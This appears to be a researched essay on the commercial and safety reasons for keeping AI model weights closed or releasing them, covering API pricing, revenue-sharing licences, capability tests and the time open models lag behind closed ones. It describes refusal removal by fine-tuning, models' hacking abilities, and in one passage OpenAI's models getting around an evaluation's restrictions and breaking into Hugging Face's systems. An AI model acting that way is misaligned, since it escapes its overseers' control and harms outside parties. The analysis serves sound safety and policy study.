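### Does a commercial motive make the safety motive false?

The 2016 email is good evidence that Sutskever, at least, believed what he said about danger, because he made a safety case for secrecy in private, before OpenAI had anything to sell. Altman's plan for board consent is even older. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, but those do not show that its safety reasons were false in the sense that its leaders did not believe them.

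It could also mean that they believed the danger was real but would have kept the models closed anyway. The 2016 email can't rule this out for GPT-3 or GPT-4. Sutskever could have been sincere in 2016 and still have had little influence on a decision that Altman and OpenAI's investors cared about for other reasons. Similarly, Brockman's diary entry about becoming a billionaire doesn't show that he would have published GPT-4 if he hadn't wanted the money.

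The court did not settle the matter either. Before the trial, the judge had let Musk argue that he gave his money on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a non-profit (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI replied that his donations came with no restrictions. On 18 May 2026 the jury found after less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their duty to its mission (Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even a verdict on the merits would have been about a charity's obligations and would not have revealed why OpenAI kept any particular model's weights.

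### Companies that have released no such records

Courts have not heard internal emails about release decisions from Meta, Mistral or Alibaba on a similar scale. OpenAI's case suggests that these companies' public reasons are more likely to be incomplete than invented. OpenAI's leaders worried about danger and needed money, but how much they said about each varied between announcements. When a company mentions only safety, revenue may still have played a part.

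OpenAI's reason for withholding one model also may not explain why it withheld the next. It probably withheld GPT-2 for safety, but sixteen months later it was selling access to GPT-3, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

The private records are perhaps most useful for understanding OpenAI's reasons for openness, which usually get less scrutiny. Sutskever valued openness for recruitment, and Altman later saw an open model as a way to hinder start-ups. If OpenAI had published that model in 2022, it would probably have cited access and research in the announcement, and outsiders would have had no easy way to learn about the competitive motive.

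## How does keeping weights closed pay, and when does releasing them pay more?

OpenAI listed revenue first when it explained why it would sell access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the weights. As long as a model is closed, customers have to accept the developer's price, which can be well above the cost of the chips and electricity used to answer each request. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model and compete for those sales.

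Companies that need money keep releasing model weights, even though doing so appears to help their competitors. Whether release pays depends mostly on how far the price falls, how much more people use the model, and how much of that use the developer can still charge for.

### What closure protects

The best evidence on prices comes from API sales. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models through one connection. It found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Several hosts can sell the same open model, so they undercut one another, and some offer it free. Closed models' prices tend to be steadier.

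A developer couldn't count on charging ten times as much just by closing its model, though. Open models were much cheaper but stayed below 30 percent of the tokens in the 2025 data, so closed models probably had advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. Wing's *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by a venture capital firm, estimates that closed developers keep more than 80 percent of their API revenue after paying to run the model, compared with 40 to 45 percent for companies that serve open models. These estimates don't come from company accounts, but they are consistent with the higher prices of closed models.

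Keeping weights closed also lets a developer decide where customers can use the model. Anthropic sells its Claude models through its own platform and several cloud companies, and still controls the terms. A developer with its own cloud can offer its best model only there, as Alibaba has done, in the hope that customers who come for the model will buy other services too. A developer can also bring users to an app, such as a coding assistant, by making it the only way to use a model.

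Customers won this way may stay for a long time. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others gave one model over 90 percent of their work. A business that has learned one model's quirks has to start again if it switches to another, and this lock-in is central to Xu and colleagues' economic model. With open weights, however, the customer can keep the model and change the host, so the developer may lose that customer's business even though its model is still in use.

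A developer that keeps its model closed can still release the weights later. Habibi treats release as a decision the developer faces every period. It can either release the model, which is irreversible, or earn another period's API profit and keep both options. If releasing and staying closed look equally profitable, it should therefore wait. This gives a commercial reason to sell access first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 over 11 days in July 2026.

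### What release can bring in

The most obvious gain from releasing weights is more users. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. People who build on Qwen learn how to use it, and Alibaba charges those who want it to host and run the models. Release can also get a small company noticed. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, which then gained a following among programmers. The later models were presumably better too, so openness may not fully explain their popularity.

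Openness may also help with hiring, as Sutskever suggested in his 2016 email. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI* (Burton and Maini, 2025) reports that by January 2024 Mistral had hired over half of the team behind Meta's first LLaMA model to work on its own open models. But Meta was also publishing weights then, so the researchers didn't have to leave to work on open models. A young company had other attractions, such as shares that might become valuable.

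A developer that is short of chips has a stronger reason to release its weights. It can't serve everyone who wants its model, so hosts make some sales that it would have missed anyway. US export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes releasing weights as a way to use hardware that other companies have already paid for. DeepSeek seems to have relied on other companies' hardware deliberately. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) explains that DeepSeek ran its public service on as few chips as possible, which made customers wait many seconds for an answer, and kept the rest for research. Moonshot had to stop accepting new sign-ups during the rush for K3.

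The shortage may be getting worse. In November 2026, Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for remote access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia after new American restrictions. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the deal.

A company can also release a model to push down the price of a rival's product. Altman had a similar aim in 2022, when he wanted an open model to make it harder for start-ups to raise money. This strategy works best for a company that makes its money from other products. When models become cheaper, people use them more, and a company that sells cloud computing or advertising may gain more from the extra activity than it would have earned by selling the model.

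Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* recommends that a closed seller respond to a good open model by cutting prices for customers who get moderate value from AI. Those who get little value switch to the cheap alternative, and those who get a lot stay. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, cost over 90 percent less per output token than OpenAI's comparable model, o1, and by July OpenAI had cut its flagship price by 80 percent, according to Zhou and colleagues. The timing fits the paper's recommendation, but prices for any given level of ability were falling fast anyway.

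An open model can take much of a rival's volume without taking most of its income. Wing estimates that US developers' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70 percent to about 30 percent in the year to July 2026. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that closed models mostly handled the expensive, valuable work while open models did cheap work in bulk. Closed developers' share of tokens therefore understates their share of spending.

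### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a developer sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $2 per million tokens. Running the model costs $0.80 per million tokens, so the developer earns $1.20 per million, or $12 million a month. Training has already happened, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison.

The developer then publishes the weights. Competition among hosts lowers the price to $1.10 per million tokens, and total use grows fivefold to 50 trillion tokens a month. The developer serves 30 percent of that, or 15 trillion tokens. This is 50 percent more than it sold before, but its profit is now only $0.30 per million tokens, so its monthly profit falls to $4.5 million.

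Suppose the licence also gives the developer 10 percent of the hosts' revenue. The hosts sell 35 trillion tokens for $38.5 million, so the developer receives another $3.85 million. Its total is $8.35 million, still $3.65 million less than it earned with the model closed.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Monthly profit from own sales | With 10 percent of hosts' revenue |
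|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4.5 million | $8.35 million |
| Use grows 1.8-fold | $1.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Use grows tenfold | $9.0 million | $16.7 million |
| Price falls only to $1.60 | $12.0 million | $17.6 million |
| Developer keeps 60 percent of use | $9.0 million | $11.2 million |
| Developer keeps 80 percent of use | $12.0 million | $13.1 million |

Without a share of hosts' revenue, the developer earns more by releasing the weights only if total use grows more than thirteenfold, the price stays above $1.60, or four-fifths of all use remains on its own service. With a 10 percent share, the break-even points fall to about sevenfold growth, a price of $1.30, or 68 percent of use.

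The lower price probably wouldn't raise use fivefold by itself. Price elasticity is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is just above one in the short run. At an elasticity of one, cutting the price from $2 to $1.10 would raise use about 1.8-fold, as in the second row of the table. The estimate may be too high for the market as a whole, because it comes from daily price changes among hosts of the same model, and some customers who respond to one host's discount are only switching from another host.

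*State of AI* found a much weaker relationship between price and use when it compared different models. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That comparison is weak evidence of how use would change if one model became cheaper, since better models usually cost more and attract more users. But neither study suggests that a 45 percent price cut alone would produce fivefold growth. Most of that growth would have to come from other effects of release, such as hosts promoting the model or customers adapting it to work they couldn't do before. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines adds to the model's use but pays neither the developer nor a host.

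The example also assumes that the closed model can keep selling for $2. If a rival publishes a similar model, the developer may have to cut its price or lose customers. If it stays closed and keeps all its sales, release with the 10 percent share earns more once the price falls below about $1.63, and release without the share earns more once it falls below $1.25. Growth after release would probably be smaller, because the rival's model would already have some of the users. Still, a developer that had a good commercial reason to withhold a model last year can have an equally good one to publish it this year.

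A shortage of chips can also reverse the result. Suppose customers would still buy 10 trillion tokens a month at $2 per million, but the developer can serve only 4 trillion. It earns $4.8 million if it keeps the weights closed. If release brings total use to 50 trillion tokens, as in the original example, the developer earns $1.2 million from its own sales, and hosts, which sell the other 46 trillion, owe it about $5.1 million. Release would leave it $1.5 million better off, though a developer with so few chips might instead keep the model closed and charge more than $2.

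Releasing the weights is even more likely to be profitable if the developer has other things to sell. In the original example, the developer makes more money by releasing them, despite a much lower profit on tokens, if the release brings in another $3.65 million a month from cloud services, support contracts or advertising.

### What hosts charge and how much business they take

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling access to models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 of these hosts served some of the same models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 hosts they observed through the Chinese service AI Ping served DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in the last quarter of 2025.

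The price often stays well above the cost of running the model, even though competition among so many sellers should push it close to that cost. Li and colleagues found that list prices for many models clustered near the original developer's price, while the hosts differed much more in speed and reliability. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven hosts were offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The drop to $1.10 in the example therefore looks too steep for a newly released flagship.

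Li and colleagues calculate that choosing the best host for each request would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8 percent compared with buying directly from the developer. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers shop around, and they did not test whether the cheaper hosts gave equally good answers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts' accuracy and found that price didn't predict it. Some cheap hosts matched the best one, while others did much worse. The more expensive hosts were faster, however.

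The original developer may have an advantage over other hosts because it can offer customers some assurance that they are getting the model as designed, but it also has to provide good service. In May 2025, DeepSeek was among the cheapest sellers of its own R1 and still lost business to hosts that responded faster. Microsoft charged two and a half times as much but responded 25 seconds sooner. Use of R1 and V3 on third-party hosts grew nearly twentyfold in the months after R1's release, according to Zhou and colleagues, while the share of tokens that DeepSeek served itself fell every month.

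DeepSeek is an extreme case because it chose to devote few chips to serving customers. The figures also cover only OpenRouter, whose users can change hosts very easily, and leave out people who buy directly from DeepSeek. A developer with more hardware and a sales team might keep well over 30 percent of its model's use. Still, DeepSeek's experience suggests that a model's popularity alone won't keep customers on the developer's own service.

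Developers may also have to cut their own prices as newer models arrive. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a third less than for K3 three months earlier. Exame reports both prices but not whether cheaper hosting, competition or lower running costs led to the cut.

### From free models to paid services

A free model can bring in paying customers. A programmer builds something that works with it, and later needs a faster service, a larger model or technical support. Mistral followed this plan in 2025. According to Burton and Maini, most of its freely licensed models were the smaller versions, and it charged for commercial use of larger ones. It also sold hosting, custom training and help with installation. A company can do this without publishing its best model, so evidence that free models attract customers doesn't by itself explain why a developer would open its flagship.

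The important number is how many users of the free weights end up paying the developer, and the closest evidence is indirect. Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* cites unnamed sources who put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $1 billion by October 2026. In June, the month before K3, it had been $300 million. (Annual recurring revenue is what a company would earn in a year if its current subscriptions and contracts continued.)

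Releasing K3 didn't ruin Moonshot's business. But Moonshot promised the weights at the same time as it launched a much better model with worldwide publicity, so a closed K3 might have earned more or less. The increase could also include subscribers to Moonshot's app who never thought about the weights. Moonshot has filed for its stock market listing confidentially, so the public can't yet check these figures against its accounts.

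There is some evidence that users stick with a model once they have it working. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older Qwen and DeepSeek models after newer versions came out, perhaps because they had already tested their software with them. This helps a developer that releases weights to attract customers if they stay on its own service, but it mainly helps the host if they use the model on another company's servers.

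### How much secrecy closure buys

Revenue and secrecy are separate reasons to keep a model's weights closed. A developer that earns nothing from its API might still want to stop rivals from learning how it built the model. An API hides almost all of the architecture, meaning the number and size of the model's layers and how they connect, but anyone with the weights and the code to run them can see it.

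Outsiders study released models and use what they find. A week after Moonshot posted K3's weights, SemiAnalysis published *Kimi K3* (2026), a long guide to the model's unusual design, including how it relates the words in a text to one another. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. If so, the release let competitors closely examine the model's main advantage.

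Published weights don't come with the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or a record of failed experiments. A rival can copy the model exactly and still not know how to train the next one. Many open developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, also describe their designs in technical reports, so rivals learn less from the weights than they would if the developer had published nothing else.

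Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't stop rivals from training their own models on its answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the replies. The new model can pick up some of the original's skills and style without its developer having access to the original's weights. At $15 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of replies would cost $15,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large models.

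An API provider can make distillation harder by limiting the number of requests, closing suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A rival that has the weights can generate as many replies as its own hardware allows and can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more informative for training than the text alone. It can also skip distillation and fine-tune the original model.

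Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that US officials have accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's closed model Fable to help create K3, and that Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. If the officials are right, keeping Fable's weights private didn't prevent a competitor from benefiting from it. If Moonshot is right, it came close to the leading closed models without needing their secrets. Either way, keeping weights closed gave less of an advantage than the resulting loss of adoption might suggest.

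Employees who leave also take knowledge with them. The researchers who moved from Meta to Mistral knew much more about training a model than anyone could learn from the LLaMA weights. Keeping weights closed probably gives a developer a lead of some months on its designs and makes copying slower and less exact. It protects the model itself much better, since a rival that distils a closed model still can't sell the original.

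### Revenue gates as a middle course

A revenue gate lets a developer publish a model's weights and still charge the companies that profit most from them. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name in their products, which brought publicity but no money. Its later licence for K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model if the company and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months.

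Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. A business of any size can use K3 internally without paying. Moonshot gives up little by allowing this, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and few customers can run it themselves. Most of the others have to use a hosting company, and nearly all of those companies need Moonshot's permission.

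Moonshot has been asking for up to 30 percent of hosts' revenue from K3, according to Reuters' sources. In August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. By 21 September Amazon was offering K3, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026) reported that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect but did not give the final percentage. Alibaba has sought similar deals for its new open model.

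A 30 percent share would not work at the prices in the invented example. A host that charges $1.10 per million tokens would owe the developer $0.33 but have only $0.30 left after the cost of running the model, so it would have to raise its price. If every host charged $1.45, each would pay the developer about $0.44 per million tokens and keep about $0.21 after costs. The developer would earn $0.65 per million on its own sales, because it owes no share on them. If it still kept 30 percent of total use, that use would have to grow 2.4-fold to match the $12 million the developer earned with the model closed. With no gate and a price of $1.10, use would have to grow more than thirteenfold.

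The gate therefore gives the developer part of the hosts' revenue and discourages hosts from undercutting its prices. This could be one reason most of K3's first hosts charged the same as Moonshot, although hosts of models without such terms often match the developer's price too. Customers pay more than they would under a permissive licence, which reduces the growth that release was meant to bring.

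Collecting the money is harder than writing the clause, partly because the developer has to know how many tokens each host sells. Reuters reports that auditing token use was one of the unresolved questions in Moonshot's talks. Large cloud companies have reasons to respect a licence, but smaller ones may not bother. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says that almost nobody complies with clauses that require displaying a model's name, and expects many companies to ignore the other terms of these complicated licences, which no court has yet tested.

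Requiring a revenue-sharing contract also creates a legal risk for a Chinese developer in the United States. Previously, an American host could download a model and sell access to it without dealing with its developer, and it was unclear whether the US government could forbid this. A revenue-sharing contract, however, is clearly a business transaction. Interconnected points out that if the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts that needed such a contract could no longer legally have one.

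## When does releasing weights add danger that an API would not?

Closing a model can pay whether or not the model is dangerous. The safety argument for withholding weights asks for more, because it rests on four premises:

1. The model can do something dangerous.
2. It does this better than the models and tools that people can already get.
3. The safeguards that work behind an API fail once the weights are public.
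4. An API contains the danger well enough to be worth the loss of openness.

If any of these four claims is false, publishing the weights adds little danger that an API would have prevented. If all four are true, release adds danger, though the benefits could still outweigh it. The argument applies to one model at one time, so it can hold for a developer's current flagship but not for last year's.

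### Is the model dangerous?

Most testing covers two dangers: models helping people with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing lab protocols, and working out why an experiment failed.

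Critics object that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practice to make a weapon, not just answers to questions about a pathogen. Many of the tests also use harmless procedures as stand-ins for dangerous ones. These are good reasons to doubt that a high score means a model is dangerous, but they don't make a low score less reassuring. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a poor score on their hacking tests strongly suggests a model lacks skills an attacker would need, while a good score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

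Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically, because researchers can build a network and let a model attack it. UK AISI's test network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on it. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it a way in. However, nobody was defending the test network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

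There is also evidence from software that people actually use. Browser makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that the best open models of late 2026 have some dangerous hacking ability, though their danger in biology is less certain.

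### Does it add to what people already have?

The second premise is about marginal risk, the extra danger from a release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) put this idea at the centre of the debate. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to name a specific threat, describe the risk and defences that would exist without open models, and then show what risk open models add. Analysts should also consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research then available on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other threats, and found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk.

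Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers with existing tools carry out 10 attacks of some kind each year. If a developer offers a new model through an API, a few attackers get past its safeguards and carry out 2 more. If it publishes the weights instead, attackers carry out 20 more than the original 10, so publishing adds 18 attacks a year compared with the API. But if a rival has already published an equally capable model, attackers can use that one, and publishing the new model adds practically nothing.

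OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test of marginal risk before it published gpt-oss. Refusal rates mean little for a model that attackers can retrain, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker would. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then gave one version extra training in biology with a web browser and another extra training on 264 practice hacking challenges.

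The team compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, usually by a small margin. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. The extra hacking training barely helped, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that even the retrained versions fell short of High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

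The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models. But OpenAI was judging a model it was preparing to release, and Wallace and colleagues admit that a real attacker with better data and tools might have drawn more capability from it. The result is also too old to show that the open models of 2026 are safe. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8 on a general index of ability, and gives Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6.

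Estimates of marginal risk also depend on which existing models the analyst compares against. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most that an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. In biology, gpt-oss added almost nothing beyond that version of o3, but it added a little beyond the models whose weights were already public.

A more serious objection to judging by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 5 points above the best open one. Ten releases that each add 3 points would raise the level by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering a model's absolute danger. Developers' written thresholds are one way to limit that danger.

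### Do safeguards survive release?

Releasing weights removes the provider's filters, monitoring and account bans, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, such as refusals, and these are easy to remove. After Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

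A developer could instead try to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could have harmful uses. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

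The filtered models contained much less knowledge about the dangerous topics and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. It was also hard to add the missing knowledge through further training, even with 10,000 rounds of weight adjustments on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo earlier kinds of safety training within a few hundred rounds, and sometimes a few dozen.

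Filtering is a limited safeguard because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The team also tried circuit-breaking, which trains a model in a way that scrambles its internal processing of dangerous topics. This helped, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a model that reasons much better may be able to work out more of what it was never taught.

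OpenAI had less success with a weaker version of this method. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all of the material, because a model can still learn a lot from half of it.

Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out facts about dangerous viruses and still have a useful model for most customers. But finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so a developer could hardly remove that skill from a coding model without ruining the product.

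More recently, Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched "modular training strategies", which Anthropic mentions as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Until someone shows that such methods work on a flagship model, a developer should assume that anyone who downloads its model can use all of the model's capabilities.

### Does an API contain the danger?

Defenders of open release reply that closed models aren't safe either. Many of them signed Microsoft's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that people can break into or misuse closed models and that the models can also fail (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

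The same month, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. This did not require anyone to download weights. Ordinary misuse is also a problem. The safety company Gray Swan compared leading models in December 2026 and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Rivals can also distil a closed model and publish the resulting model's weights.

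An API also does little good if the provider doesn't guard it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks. They published these results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits without an obviously criminal purpose, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison.

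An API is still useful despite these limits, because it only has to be safer than public weights, and a provider can respond to the misuse it discovers. It offers less protection against a government that can steal the weights, though such a government may also be able to train its own model.

This gives outsiders another way to examine a developer's motives. A developer that says it withheld the weights for safety should be running safeguards on its API that a downloader could remove. If the API will help almost anyone with almost anything, safety is a poor explanation for keeping the weights private.

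### How far behind are open models?

Even an API with perfect safeguards protects the public only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding when the best closed models were about as good as a new open one.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. In October 2025, it found that the best open models were on average 3 months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed models. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at 4 months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are less precise than these averages suggest. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the 8-point gap.

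UK AISI tested only hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically skilled beginners to problems that usually need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

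Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives an estimate for GLM-5.3. The table also includes a September figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

| Published | Ability | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
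| September 2026 | General | Just over 4 months | Mozilla, according to Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The two hacking estimates used different tests and different models, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen. Both could also be too high or too low. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably made them look slightly worse than they are. But *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, so a general lag of 4 months could really be nearly 8.

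Averages also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks open models can look strong on narrow tests but sometimes lack the best closed models' ability to generalise. The K3 results fit this view. On average, the leading American models reached step 28.5 of the simulated company attack, 11.5 steps further than K3. In a separate test on the software behind the Chrome browser, they gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while K3 never did. For these comparisons, the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do.

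UK AISI also warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jump in hacking ability it saw when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At a lag of 6 or 7 months, an equivalent open model would have been due in October or November.

### Permanent closure or delay

The case for keeping a model closed permanently is weaker if a rival will soon publish an equally capable one. In the invented example, publishing the weights led to 18 more attacks a year than offering the model through an API. If a rival publishes an equally capable model after four months, the developer prevents 6 of those attacks by waiting until then. Keeping the weights private for the rest of the year prevents no more, because attackers use the rival's model instead.

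Those four months could still help defenders. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If they use the time well, some of the later attacks will fail too.

But the lag is short partly because other developers keep publishing. Each can say that someone else will soon release a similar model, and each release makes this more likely. A single company can reasonably treat the lag as fixed, but a government or a group of leading developers can't, because their decisions would change it. Closed developers also influence the lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that distillation from American models helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of them.

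How much a delay helps also depends on how quickly people can defend themselves. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, although the Firefox attacks show that even a short wait for the update can be dangerous. Defences against a new virus take much longer, several years even when the work goes well, according to Amodei, who cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. A four-month delay would therefore give little protection against a biological weapon. Withholding weights helps against that danger mainly if every developer with such a model does so.

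Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer is delaying a release for safety or for revenue. The difference is that a developer worried about danger should be able to say what would end the delay, such as a repaired flaw, a test result or a comparable model becoming public. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes making such conditions part of a formal bargain, in which American developers would release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests, and antitrust law would in return allow them to cooperate on security.

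Moonshot's 11-day wait before releasing K3's weights was probably not for safety. It had announced the release date before UK AISI and CAISI published their findings, and it then released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The findings may have reassured Moonshot, since K3 was well behind the best closed models. But K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in such tests, so the release gave attackers a more capable model to download.

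### Should open and closed models face the same tests?

Microsoft's letter came out amid reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

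Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks that open models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, but that a ban on their use by American businesses wouldn't help, since the people likely to misuse a model mostly aren't legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.)

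He disagrees with the letter mainly about who gains from wide access. By his account, its signatories say that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology. In cybersecurity, defenders of open release have a good example in Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the reply of Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a technology company with skilled staff can deploy an open model far more quickly than a hospital can.

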